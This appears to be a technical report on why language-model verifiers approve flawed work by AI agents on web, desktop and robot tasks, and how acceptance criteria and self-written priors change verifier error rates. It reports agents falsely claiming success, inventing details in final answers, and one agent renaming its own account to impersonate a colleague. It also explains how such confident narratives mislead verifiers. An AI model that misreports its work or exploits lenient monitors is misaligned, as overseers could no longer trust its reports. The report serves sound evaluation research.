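# Why language-model verifiers approve flawed agent work, and what explicit acceptance criteria change

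## How a verifier's errors are counted, and what an acceptance criterion is

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that acts on an environment, such as a website, a file system or a company's booking software, through a series of clicks, commands and tool calls. Agents make mistakes, and people cannot read every run, so developers often have a verifier check the work. The verifier is a second language model or another call to the same one. Verifiers also make mistakes. A frequent one is approving work that is wrong, which researchers have measured on web agents, among others. One proposed remedy is an acceptance criterion, which is a stated condition, specific to the task or step, that must hold for the work to pass.

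Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest two-metre USB-C cable in an online shop. The agent searches for "USB-C cable 2 m", opens the first result, pays 12 dollars and reports that it has bought the cheapest one. But the shop sorts its results by popularity, and a 7-dollar cable of the same length is on the second page. The verifier's input shows a search, a cable of the right length, a payment and a confirmation page, and the verifier approves the purchase.

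That input is the trajectory, the record of the run. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the user's prompt followed by each action and what the environment returned. A script could check whether the purchase was right, without relying on the verifier's opinion, by looking up every cable in the shop's database and comparing prices. A trusted source of labels like this is called an oracle, and without one nobody can compute a verifier's error rates. Experiments use either human annotators or a script that reads the true state of the environment as the oracle. Automatic oracles can be inaccurate. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had people spot-check an automatic scorer of trivia answers and found that it had marked about 30% of the correct answers as wrong, mostly because its list of acceptable phrasings was incomplete.

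A verifier can judge the finished run or each step as it happens. In the shop, a check at the end comes after the payment, while a verifier checking the second action could flag that the agent opened the top result of a list not sorted by price. Some evidence suggests that early checks would have errors to find. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the first fault that led to the failure. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, so the percentages are approximate.

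### Counting the verdicts

Each verdict falls into one of four cells.

| | The work is correct | The work is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier approves** | Correct approval. Share of correct work: true positive rate (TPR) | False approval. Share of wrong work: false-approval rate = 1 − TNR |
| **Verifier rejects** | False rejection. Share of correct work: false-rejection rate = 1 − TPR | Correct rejection. Share of wrong work: true negative rate (TNR) |

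Each rate in the table is a fraction of its column total. A false-approval rate of 50% means that half of the wrong runs pass, not that half of the approvals are wrong. A lenient verifier, one that tends to approve, has both a high false-approval rate and a high TPR.

Papers name these errors differently. Most papers on agents treat "correct" as the positive class and call a false approval a "false positive". Others treat "error found" as the positive class. In *E-valuator*, the false alarm rate is the rate of flagging successful trajectories. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) counts a false alarm when a model reports an error in a solution that human annotators had marked correct. Both are false rejections in the table above, so a falling "false alarm rate" in these papers can mean that the verifier has become more lenient.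 The unit being counted also varies. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) defines its false-accept rate as the share of absent checklist elements that the judge marks present. A verifier can judge most checklist items correctly and still approve a failed run because it misjudged one essential item.

### Why accuracy and recall can look good

In a hypothetical example, an agent completes 900 of 1,000 tasks correctly, and the verifier approves 882 of the 900 correct runs and 50 of the 100 wrong ones. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 93.2%. Its recall, another name for the TPR, is 98%. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of approvals that are right, is 96.3%. All three scores are high even though the verifier approved half of the wrong runs. A verifier that approved every run without checking would score 90% on accuracy,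 100% on recall and 94.7% on F1.

Real verifiers come close to this. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge language-model feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so overall accuracy stayed high and hid how rarely the judges rejected invalid feedback.

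Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging the TPR and the TNR instead. This average, called balanced accuracy, gives correct and wrong work equal weight, however much there is of each. The invented verifier scores 74% and the approve-everything verifier scores 50%, the same as a coin toss. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, selecting by balanced accuracy identified the best judge for ranking models in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1.

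A user who receives only approved work needs a different number: how much of it is wrong. That depends on the agent too. Write $s$ for the agent's success rate, $F$ for the false-approval rate and $R$ for the false-rejection rate. The verifier approves a share $s(1-R)$ of all runs rightly and $(1-s)F$ wrongly, so

$$\text{share of approved work that is wrong} = \frac{(1-s)F}{s(1-R) + (1-s)F}.$$

With $s$ = 0.9, $F$ = 0.5 and $R$ = 0.02, 5.4% of the approved work is wrong, which many users could accept. If the same verifier checks an agent that succeeds on only 30% of its tasks, the share rises to 54%. An error rate from a benchmark with a strong agent is therefore a poor guide to how much approved work is wrong on harder tasks, unless one repeats the calculation with the agent's success rate on those tasks.

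The denominator of the formula is the agent's apparent success rate, which is the verifier's raw approval rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use it to show how far, and in which direction, this rate can differ from the true success rate. With the invented verifier, the 30% agent has an apparent success rate of 64% and the 90% agent has one of 93%, so a true gap of 60 points shrinks to 29. Collot and colleagues derive the shrinkage factor, TPR − $F$, which is 0.48 here.

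### Discrimination and threshold

A verifier that rejects everything has a false-approval rate of zero. So when someone adds an acceptance criterion and false approvals fall, the verifier may have become better at telling wrong work from right. Or it may just require more evidence before it approves anything, and reject correct work along with the wrong.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to experiments on perception, separates the two. Imagine that every run presents the verifier with some amount of apparent evidence of success. Correct runs present more on average than wrong ones, but the two distributions overlap. The verifier approves whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and its symbol is $d'$ ("d-prime"). The threshold's position, $c$, is its distance from the point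 halfway between the two averages. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas, which in the present terms read

$$d' = z(\text{TPR}) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{TPR}) + z(F)\,].$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. A $d'$ of 0 means that the verifier cannot tell right from wrong. A negative $c$ means that it leans towards approval, and a positive $c$ that it leans towards rejection. These signs are reversed in papers that treat "error found" as the positive class, such as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where a more negative $c$ means a stronger disposition to reject. If a rate is exactly 0 or 1, $z$ is infinite and researchers substitute a value slightly inside the range, which makes $d'$ unreliable in small samples.

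Now suppose that a developer has a lenient verifier and tries out two replacements.

| Verifier | TPR | False-approval rate | $d'$ | $c$ | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.64 | −0.82 | 72.5% |
| Merely stricter | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 0.02 | 79.5% |
| Better | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2.49 | −0.40 | 87.5% |

Both replacements cut false approvals from 50% to 20%, so that figure alone can't distinguish them. On 100 correct and 100 wrong runs, each catches 30 more failures than the original, but the stricter one also makes 16 more false rejections, while the better one makes no more. Balanced accuracy rises for both. The stricter verifier gains seven points, although its $d'$ is unchanged apart from rounding. Balanced accuracy corrects for unequal numbers of correct and wrong runs, but it doesn't separate discrimination from threshold.

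In *Beyond Consensus*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the 14 judges at rejecting invalid feedback, with a TNR of 53.5%, and the worst at approving valid feedback, with a TPR of 83.8%. Those rates give a $d'$ of 1.07 and a $c$ of −0.45. A judge exactly at the bounds that describe most of the others, a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, would have a $d'$ of 1.08 and a $c$ of −1.21. The comparison is rough because those bounds summarise a group, but Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have caught more errors mainly because it was stricter.

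A stricter verifier may be the right choice if a false approval does far more harm than a false rejection, as it might with payments. But shifting a verifier's threshold often takes much less effort than writing a criterion. In the study by Mazaheri and Mazaheri, an instruction to be lenient cut false rejections of correct mathematical solutions by 14 percentage points on one model and by 4 on another. On a third, the effect was too small to establish.

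Thresholds can also move unintentionally. The same authors placed a finished exchange, in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution, before the solution to be judged. The threshold moved towards approval in all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording. No change in $d'$ remained significant after statistical correction, though their test for $d'$ was only half as sensitive. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models whether an answer to a question about an image was correct, with and without an explanation supporting the answer. Ordinary plausible explanations lowered the rejection rate by about 13 points for wrong answers and about 11 points for correct ones. Accuracy fell by less than two points, and average $d'$ did not clearly change. This result is relevant to agents because their trajectories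 often include the agent's own explanation of why each action was sensible. In *Represented but misread* (2026), adding a sentence about how common one of the two classes was shifted $c$ by 0.42 on average.

An acceptance criterion is also text added to a prompt, so it will probably move the threshold somewhat, whatever else it does. Stanislaw and Todorov cite work showing a similar effect in juries, where the definition of "reasonable doubt" in the judge's instructions changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent.

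To tell whether a criterion improved discrimination or only moved the threshold, one needs both the TPR and the false-approval rate, measured on the same work with and without the criterion.

Even then, $d'$ should be used with some caution, because the formulas assume that evidence from correct and from wrong work varies equally widely. Cacioli tested three small language models on factual questions and found that the spread for wrong answers was roughly half to four-fifths of the spread for correct ones. The models were rating their own answers, so the figures may not carry over to verifiers. If they did, the error could be large. With a ratio of 0.6, the original verifier in the table could tighten its threshold until $F$ fell to 0.20, keep a TPR of 0.87, and show a $d'$ of 1.98 instead of 1.64 with no gain in discrimination. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures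 like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, simulated thousands of memory experiments and found false gains of this sort in all the standard measures, including TPR − $F$. Their preferred measure, $d_a$, corrects for the unequal spread, but estimating that spread requires graded confidence ratings rather than plain yes-or-no verdicts.

Moving a threshold pushes the TPR and the false-approval rate in the same direction. So if the false-approval rate falls while the TPR holds steady or rises, by more than chance would explain, the verifier has become better at telling wrong work from right. This conclusion doesn't depend on any of the assumptions above.

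### Kinds of criterion

The word "criterion" has several meanings in this literature, and some kinds of criteria help a verifier much more than others. The cable purchase shows the range.

| Kind | What the verifier receives |
|---|---|
| None | "Did the agent complete the task correctly?" |
| General rubric | "The agent satisfied every constraint the user stated. The agent's final report is accurate." |
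| Written for the task | "The order contains one USB-C cable two metres long, and no other such cable in the shop has a lower price." |
| Written for one step | "Before the agent opens a product page, the results are sorted by price, lowest first." |
| Executable code | A program that reads the order and the catalogue from the shop's database and compares the prices |

A rubric is a list of criteria against which a verifier scores work. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), Chen, Han and colleagues say these criteria should be explicit, organised, separable from one another and open to independent checking. They distinguish analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions of quality on separate scales, from atomic rubrics, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question. Either kind can be used to judge the final output or the steps that led to it.

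The general rubric in the table applies to almost any task, so the verifier still has to work out what the constraints were and what would count as meeting them. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) contrasts two criteria for medical advice. "Include all relevant clinical facts" leaves the judge to decide which facts are relevant. The other criterion specifies what to include, which is guidance on the acetaminophen dose for a user who weighs 50 kg. The criterion written for the cable task likewise directs the verifier to the prices of the cables the agent did not buy. If the trajectory doesn't contain those prices, a careful verifier can at least notice that the evidence is missing. A specific criterion might therefore raise the verifier's discrimination and not just its caution.

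A criterion that covers only the result can miss damage done along the way. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. If it had eventually obtained the repository, a check on the outcome alone would have passed the run despite the renamed account. They therefore specify a task in four parts: the required outcome, conditions that must stay true throughout, the actions the agent may take, and a budget.

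Unlike the other kinds, executable code gives a verdict that a confident final report cannot influence. The code can still check the wrong condition. For example, a script that only confirmed that an order existed would pass the 12-dollar cable every time. The code also needs access to the state it checks, which a test environment usually provides but a live website may not.

### Who writes the criterion, and when

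An acceptance criterion can come from a person, a planner (the model that divides a task into parts), the verifier itself, or the worker (the agent whose output is under review). The evidence so far best supports having people write it. In *RubricRAG* (2026), language-model judges separated good responses from bad better with rubrics that people wrote for the individual query than with coarser rubrics or none. Rubrics that models wrote without examples were sensible but mostly generic and under-specified. *RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates two faults a rubric can have. Omitting an essential criterion leaves an error unchecked, and including a criterion that is too loose lets an incorrect response through. The criterion "The agent bought a two-metre USB-C cable" has both faults.

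Paying people to write criteria is expensive, though, and much of the interest is in criteria that models write for themselves. In a baseline from *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the judge reads only the user's prompt, writes four to seven yes-or-no questions, and scores the candidate responses against them. When the worker writes the criteria, its misunderstandings of the task can also end up in them. If it took "cheapest" to mean "first in the list", its criterion will probably repeat the mistake, and a verifier that applies the criterion faithfully will approve the work.

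It also matters when the criterion is written, because an author who has already seen the work may fit the criterion to it. The effect of plausible explanations in the study by Cai and colleagues suggests that a model would do so readily. A criterion fixed before the run cannot be fitted to the result. But an author who has seen the work, or a collection of past failures, can name problems that nobody foresaw. Suppose the 7-dollar cable costs 6 dollars to deliver and the 12-dollar cable ships free. The agent that bought the 12-dollar cable then made the cheaper purchase, but a criterion written in advance about listed prices would reject it.

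## Web, desktop and robot agents: the same verifier with and without a prior statement of good behaviour

A verifier can write its own criterion before it sees the work. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Let's Think in Two Steps* on agents that operate websites, desktop applications and a robot arm. They first measured how often multimodal language models, which read images as well as text, approved failed runs when the prompt asked only for a verdict. They then had the same models describe how such a task is normally done before showing them the run.

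### The runs and their labels

The main experiment used about 1,300 runs. Of these, 910 came from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks on a shop, a classified-ads site and a forum. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 47% of these tasks. The rest of the runs came from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop applications. UI-TARS-1.5, a model specialised in operating graphical interfaces, succeeded on 22% of those.

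The verifier received the whole run as screenshots alternating with the agent's actions. It labelled the run "success", "partial success" or "failure", and only "success" counted as approval. Andrade and colleagues tried at least 13 model families and 28 prompt templates in all. Their main comparison covers 12 models from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta, and they tested two of these models both with and without extended reasoning.

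Andrade and colleagues used the benchmarks' own scripts as the oracle, after some repairs. The original VisualWebArena scripts passed only 58% of the web runs that people had judged successful for another benchmark, AgentRewardBench. The team fixed parsing bugs and wrong annotations, and rewrote instructions that left out something the script required. The corrected scripts passed 92% of the successful runs and none of the failed ones. They still check only a few states of the website, so an agent that picks the cheapest product by chance, without comparing prices, can pass.

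### How often plain verifiers approve failures

Andrade and colleagues found that verifiers tend to judge flawed runs successful, even when given carefully written instructions. They call this agreement bias, and it is leniency in the sense defined earlier. Across both benchmarks combined, the verifiers approved between 80% and 96% of the correct runs. Their TNR ranged from 34% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 78% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, which means they approved between 22% and 66% of the failed runs.

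Newer models do better on ordinary runs. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 27 models judge 1,019 human-labelled runs on websites, phones and desktops. Claude Opus 4.8 approved 91% of the successes and rejected 89% of the failures, and GPT-5.5 differed by about one percentage point on each rate. Wrong approvals still outnumbered wrong rejections, by three to one across all the judges and by about two to one among the strongest. A few models were too strict instead. GPT-5.2, for example, rejected 92% of the failures but approved only 73% of the successes.

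The same study has a subset of 284 hard runs, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. On these, Opus 4.8 approved 70% of the successes and 30% of the failures, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.0 and a $c$ of about zero. It no longer leaned towards approval, but it still approved failures because it distinguished them poorly from successes. Gemini 3.5 Flash approved half of the hard failures and GPT-4o approved 83%.

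Leniency also depends on more than the model. In *OSReward*, Gemini 3 Flash approved 97% of the successes and 20% of the failures. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the same model as a plain judge in three other test environments. It approved 15% to 28% of the failures but only 60% to 75% of the successes, and in two of the environments it leaned towards rejection. The prompts, runs and labels all differed between the studies, so it's unclear which of them changed the model's threshold for approval. Developers probably have to measure a verifier's false-approval rate in the set-up where they will use it.

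### Why verifiers lean towards approval

One VisualWebArena task was to buy the cheapest deodorant in a category with the word "killer" on the packaging. The agent searched for "deodorant killer", put the first result in the cart and stopped, without comparing prices or checking out. A verifier told to reason step by step wrote that the agent had added the cheapest such deodorant and completed all the necessary steps.

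Andrade and colleagues think the model's reasoning contributes to the bias by rationalising the flawed run. Their own ablation suggests that the written reasoning isn't the source, though, because the verdicts were just as lenient without it. On the web runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 47% when instructed to reason, and 91% and 44% without that instruction.

A related explanation is that verifiers trust the agent's account of its own work. In *OSReward*, removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 23% of the verdicts. Replacing the screenshots with others changed only 5% to 7%, about as many as rerunning the same judge on the same input. The researchers conclude that judges rely on the agent's narrative, so they approve failed runs that end with a confident claim of success. This is plausible, but accuracy also fell by seven points without the text, so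 the text contained real evidence. Removing only the thoughts changed 12% of the verdicts and lowered accuracy by about two points. The verifiers that Andrade and colleagues tested were lenient even though they saw the agent's actions without its reasoning.

Andrade and colleagues also suggest causes in training. Pretraining may store knowledge in a form that a model can retrieve only when the prompt is framed suitably. Training on human ratings may teach the model to confuse satisfying the rater with being truthful. These are hypotheses, and the study didn't test them by comparing models before and after such training. One result fits the first hypothesis. Giving the plain verifier a web-search tool left it at a TPR of 92% and a TNR of 44%, so it probably didn't lack facts.

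The evidence on the gap in ability between agent and verifier is firmer, because the experiment varied that gap directly. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

| Verifier | Agent | TPR | TNR | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 47% | 1.21 | −0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 63% | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | 80% | 63% | 1.17 | −0.25 |
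| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 28% | 0.89 | −1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | 85% | 42% | 0.83 | −0.62 |

The weaker verifier is worse at telling successes from failures, whichever agent it judges. Changing the agent hardly affects $d'$ but shifts $c$ a lot. Five pairs of models are too few to establish why, but the results fit a simple explanation. A stronger agent's failures may look more like successes, and its successes may look more convincing too, so a verifier that keeps the same threshold approves more of both. If so, replacing an agent with a better one can make the verifier more lenient even though the verifier itself hasn't changed.

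Short runs are the hardest to judge. Three comparable verifiers had an average TNR of 40% on web runs of up to five steps and 89% on desktop runs of more than 30 steps. The desktop figure is higher largely because an agent still working after 30 steps has usually gone visibly wrong.

The answer scale also matters. When the verifier could answer only "success" or "failure", its TPR on web runs stayed at 90%, but its TNR fell from 47% to 36%. Many runs that would have been labelled "partial success", which counts as a rejection, became approvals. Because the TPR didn't change, the third label made the verifier better at telling good runs from bad ones, not just stricter. On desktop runs the difference was only two points. Finer scales brought no further gain. When verifiers gave a confidence score instead, 74% of the scores fell in the top tenth of the scale, and verifiers rarely chose "uncertain"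 when the template included it.

GPT-4.1 Mini rejected only 31% of the failed web runs, all of which came from a Gemini agent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 47% of the same runs. This leniency is therefore not the better-known bias in which a model favours its own text, and using a verifier from a different family than the agent is not enough to remove it.

### Why more votes from one model don't help

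A common way to make a model more reliable is to sample several answers and take the majority. Andrade and colleagues sampled eight verdicts per run. The true negative rate (TNR) went from 47% to 48% on web runs and from 63% to 62% on desktop runs.

Voting makes the likelier verdict on a given run even more likely. If a single sample rejects a failed run with probability 0.6, a majority of nine independent samples rejects it 73% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, the majority rejects it only 27% of the time, so voting makes the verdict worse. On failed web runs, a sampled verdict was correct 48% of the time on average, so the runs where voting helps and those where it hurts roughly cancel out. Extended reasoning raised the average to 55%, but voting added nothing there either. Pooling different models is a different case, though their errors also overlap.

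### Self-Grounded Verification

The remedy that Andrade and colleagues propose, Self-Grounded Verification, splits the judgement into two calls to the model:

1. The model receives the task and the first screenshot, but nothing that the agent did. It describes how people typically accomplish tasks like this one. Andrade and colleagues call this description a prior.
2. The model receives the usual verifier prompt with the full run, plus the prior under the heading of general knowledge. The prompt warns that the prior may contain irrelevant material. The model then gives its verdict.

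In symbols, with $q$ for the task, $s_0$ for the first screenshot, $C$ for the instructions and $\tau$ for the trajectory, the model samples a prior $\hat{k}$ and then a verdict $v$:

$$\hat{k} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid q, s_0, C), \qquad v \sim P(\,\cdot \mid q, \tau, C, \hat{k}).$$

For the deodorant task, the prior listed steps such as opening the category, sorting the results by price, checking the packaging and proceeding to checkout. With that text in its prompt, the verifier noted that the agent had not confirmed the word on the packaging or sorted by price, and it withheld approval.

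The prior helped little unless the model wrote it before seeing the run. When the model wrote the prior and the verdict in a single response, with the run already in view, the TPR was 90% and the TNR 49%, almost the same as with no prior. Moving the prior into a separate earlier call, with the prompts otherwise unchanged, gave 85% and 67%. A prompt written specially for that call gave 84% and 71%. Andrade and colleagues explain that a model that has seen the run tends to write a prior that matches it. These results are direct evidence for fixing a criterion before anyone looks at the work.

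A later comparison in *VeriCUA* found a similar pattern. One of its baselines derives key points from the task and checks them against screenshots in a single call. On the hard runs from *OSReward*, this checklist judge had a higher accuracy than a plain judge (63% against 57%) but a lower balanced accuracy (62.5% against 64.8%). Given the mix of successes and failures in that set, the checklist judge must have been stricter, with a TPR of about 60% against 84% and a TNR of about 65% against 46%. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered the checklist judge's balanced accuracy to 58.4%. On three easier sets, the checklist judge's balanced accuracy was one to five points higher than the plain judge's. The two judges also saw different selections of screenshots, so the checklist may not explain the whole difference.

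The prior can come from a different model than the verifier. Priors from Qwen3-VL or GPT-5 worked as well for Gemini 2.5 Flash as its own, and those from the weaker Flash-Lite lowered each rate by about two points. Even after Andrade and colleagues added random noise to the priors, the TNR was 68%. These results leave open how much the content of the prior matters. The ablations don't include a verifier given a fluent description of an unrelated task, or one simply told to be sceptical. Either would help separate the effect of the content from that of a longer and more demanding prompt.

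### Stricter, or better at telling failure from success?

For the web runs, Andrade and colleagues also tried a human-written rubric from earlier work by Pan and colleagues. This allows a comparison of three verifiers built on the same model.

| Verifier | TPR | TNR | False-approval rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with step-by-step reasoning | 90% | 47% | 53% | 1.21 | −0.68 |
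| Human-written rubric for the benchmark | 83% | 53% | 47% | 1.03 | −0.44 |
| Self-written prior | 84% | 71% | 29% | 1.55 | −0.22 |

The rubric cut false approvals by six percentage points and correct approvals by seven, so it made the verifier stricter but no better at telling successful runs from failed ones. With roughly 430 successful and 480 failed runs, each $d'$ has a standard error of about 0.1. The apparent drop from 1.21 to 1.03 may therefore be due to chance, but the rise to 1.55 with the prior probably isn't.

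The prior also made the verifier stricter. If the plain verifier had kept the same $d'$ but tightened its threshold until its TPR was 84%, its TNR would have been about 58%. Strictness therefore accounts for roughly 11 of the 24 points gained in TNR, and better discrimination for the other 13. This split assumes that the evidence from correct and failed runs varies equally. If the evidence from failed runs varied only half as much, strictness alone could have raised the TNR to 69%, which is almost the whole gain.

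Another experiment in the study does not rely on this assumption. Andrade and colleagues took eight verdicts per run, used the share of "success" verdicts as a graded score, and chose the best cut-off on 605 labelled runs. They then applied it to the remaining third of the benchmark. The plain verifier reached a TPR of 77% and a TNR of 68%, which is again a $d'$ of 1.21, so tuning had only moved its threshold. The verifier with the prior, tuned in the same way, reached 79% and 78%. It was better on both rates, which moving a threshold cannot achieve. The area under the curve, the probability that a random successful run scores higher than a random failed one, was 73% for the plain verifier and 83% with the prior.

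The gain also held across models. On the web runs, $d'$ computed from the published rates rose by between 0.1 and 0.4 in all 14 configurations. For OpenAI's o1, the TPR rose from 80% to 83% and the TNR from 62% to 73%.

The desktop results are less clear. With the prior, Gemini 2.5 Flash's TNR rose from 63% to 81%, but its TPR fell from 97% to 92%, so $d'$ only rose from 2.21 to 2.28. GPT-4.1's $d'$ didn't change. GPT-5 improved, with its TNR rising from 86% to 92% while its TPR stayed at 90%. Fewer than 80 of the desktop runs were successful, so two or three verdicts can change these values of $d'$ noticeably.

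Andrade and colleagues conclude that self-written priors can surpass human-written rubrics, but their comparison doesn't really support that, for two reasons. First, the human rubric was general, with a rule or two for each of three kinds of web task (finding information, reaching a page and changing content), while the prior was written for the individual task. Second, the prompts differed in more than the rubric. As printed in the appendix, the rubric prompt contained the list of actions and only the last screenshot, whereas the other two verifiers saw a screenshot for every step. With only the last screenshot, a verifier has little chance of noticing a cheaper product in earlier search results.

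The rubric verifier also failed to apply a rule in its rubric. Under that rule, an agent asked for the top-searched items in a shop should sort by number of searches, and has probably failed the task if it doesn't. In one run, the agent had to buy the least expensive red blanket and took the first search result. The verifier wrote that the agent had not compared prices and that the agent's final message was misleading, but still approved the run because the agent had added a red blanket to the cart.

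### Correct runs that the prior leads a verifier to reject

On the web runs, the prior lowered the verifier's TPR by six points. Some of the extra rejections depend on what counts as correct. In one run, the agent had to buy the cheapest canvas print with grapes from a certain category. It searched, clicked on the first result and bought it, and the script passed the run. The verifier with the prior rejected the run because nothing in it showed that the print was the cheapest or came from that category. The verifier without the prior approved it, claiming without evidence that the agent had identified the cheapest print.

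Whether that rejection is an error depends on whether the user wants the right print or a reliable way of finding it. For tasks that ask for an answer, the annotators of *OSReward* took the second view and counted even a correct answer as a failure unless the agent had obtained or verified it through the environment. Andrade and colleagues show a one-step run that would fail under this rule, in which the agent correctly named a listing's location without opening the listing and the script passed it. They don't report how many of the rejected successes were lucky runs like this one, so we don't know how much good work the prior led the verifier to reject.

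Other rejections are plainly too strict because a prior describes how people usually do a task, not what must hold for the work to pass. An agent can skip a usual step and still do the job properly. The project page by Andrade and colleagues describes a task that asked for the engine hours of the most recently listed red boat. The agent opened the boats category and read the answer off the listing there. The verifier first insisted on a search and then on opening the listing, and the agent gave the same correct answer three times.

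### What happens when agents act on the verdicts

In a second set of experiments, the verifier supervised the agent during the task. On VisualWebArena, it ran when the agent declared the task finished. If the verifier judged the task incomplete, it wrote feedback and the agent continued. On OSWorld, it ran every five steps. On the robot task, it checked the scene every 20 time steps and could trigger a new plan.

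| Share of tasks completed | No verifier | Plain verifier | Verifier with prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 45% | 46% | 54% |
| OSWorld | 22% | 24% | 27% |
| Robot arm, both subtasks | 24% | 16% | 32% |

The plain verifier achieved little on the web tasks because it approved flawed behaviour in 30% of them instead of correcting the agent. With the prior, about 10% of the tasks went from failure to success after feedback. The verifier wrongly rejected successful work in another 7.4% of the tasks, but in most of these the agent's next result still passed. Only 0.8% of the tasks went from success to failure. In one of those, either Ohio or Pennsylvania would have been an acceptable answer, but the verifier required the cheapest option across both states, and the agent ran out of steps.

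False rejections did little harm here because the agent could try again. They would do more harm in a pipeline that discards every rejected run, for example when selecting training data. Supervision with the prior used 2.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone, and the plain verifier used 1.5 times as many.

The timing of the checks mattered less than the prior. On OSWorld, checking only at the end gave 23.4% with the plain verifier and 24.9% with the prior. Checking every five steps gave 24.3% with the plain verifier and 26.5% with the prior.

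Andrade and colleagues also let the web agent retry each task after it had seen the verifier's verdict and written a reflection on its last attempt. The oracle's verdicts raised the success rate by up to 21 points over three rounds. The verifier with the prior raised it by up to 10 points, and with the verifier without the prior, the agent soon stopped improving.

The robot results are the weakest evidence. The robot had to insert an L-shaped piece into a base and hang a tool on it, with only 50 attempts per condition. The three percentages in the table stand for 12, 8 and 16 completed tasks, and chance could easily produce differences of that size. The prior also took a different form. The model predicted what the scene should look like at the current time step, then compared the camera image with its prediction.

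## The Universal Verifier: a rubric written for each web task

The Universal Verifier, described in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), judges recorded runs of agents that operate websites. A model writes a list of what each task requires, with points for each requirement. This list replaces a description of how people usually do the task, which can lead a verifier to reject an agent that found a shorter way. The Universal Verifier approved 1% of the failed runs in one human-labelled set and 8% in another, while two widely used judges approved between 22% and 60% of the same failures.

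### The judges it was built to replace

*WebVoyager* (2024) introduced a benchmark of tasks on live websites and a model judge to score them. The judge, originally GPT-4V, receives the task, the agent's final answer and the screenshots, but not the list of actions. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 85.3% of 300 runs when it received every screenshot, and on 75.3% when it received only the last one. The judge is probably lenient because its prompt instructs it to trust a screenshot that contradicts the answer, but to "choose to believe the content" when the answer contains something that no screenshot shows. The judge will therefore accept a price that the agent invented unless a screenshot shows a different one.

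Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, traced many of this judge's false approvals to claims that agents had invented in their final answers. Some developers had reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager's tasks. On 300 new tasks across 136 websites, human annotators found that four of six agents succeeded about 30% of the time and the best, OpenAI's Operator, 61%. The judge's errors explain only part of that gap, because the old tasks were also easier. A simple agent that ran one Google search and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of them.

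In WebJudge, the judge built by Xue and colleagues, a model first lists the key points of the task from its description alone. It then rates each screenshot for relevance, keeps the most relevant, and gives a verdict based on those screenshots, the key points and the list of actions. It does not use the final answer, so an invented claim there can't affect the verdict. Using o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, against 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge. The key points are a simple acceptance criterion, written before the model looks at the run, although Rosset and colleagues list WebJudge as using no rubric. Comparing WebJudge with the Universal Verifier therefore doesn't show how a judge performs without criteria.

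*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 model judges on 1,302 web runs labeled by experts. No judge reached 70% precision, the share of approvals that are right. The best, a GPT-4o judge, had a precision of 69.8% and a TPR of 83%. Precision was low partly because only about 27% of the runs were successes, and these figures imply a false-approval rate of roughly 14%. More than half of the runs had exhausted their step budget, and 94% of those had failed, so many of the failures were probably easy to spot. WebJudge with o4-mini later reached 82% precision on this benchmark, partly by being strict. On one group of tasks, it put an agent's success rate at 33%, compared with the experts' 55%.

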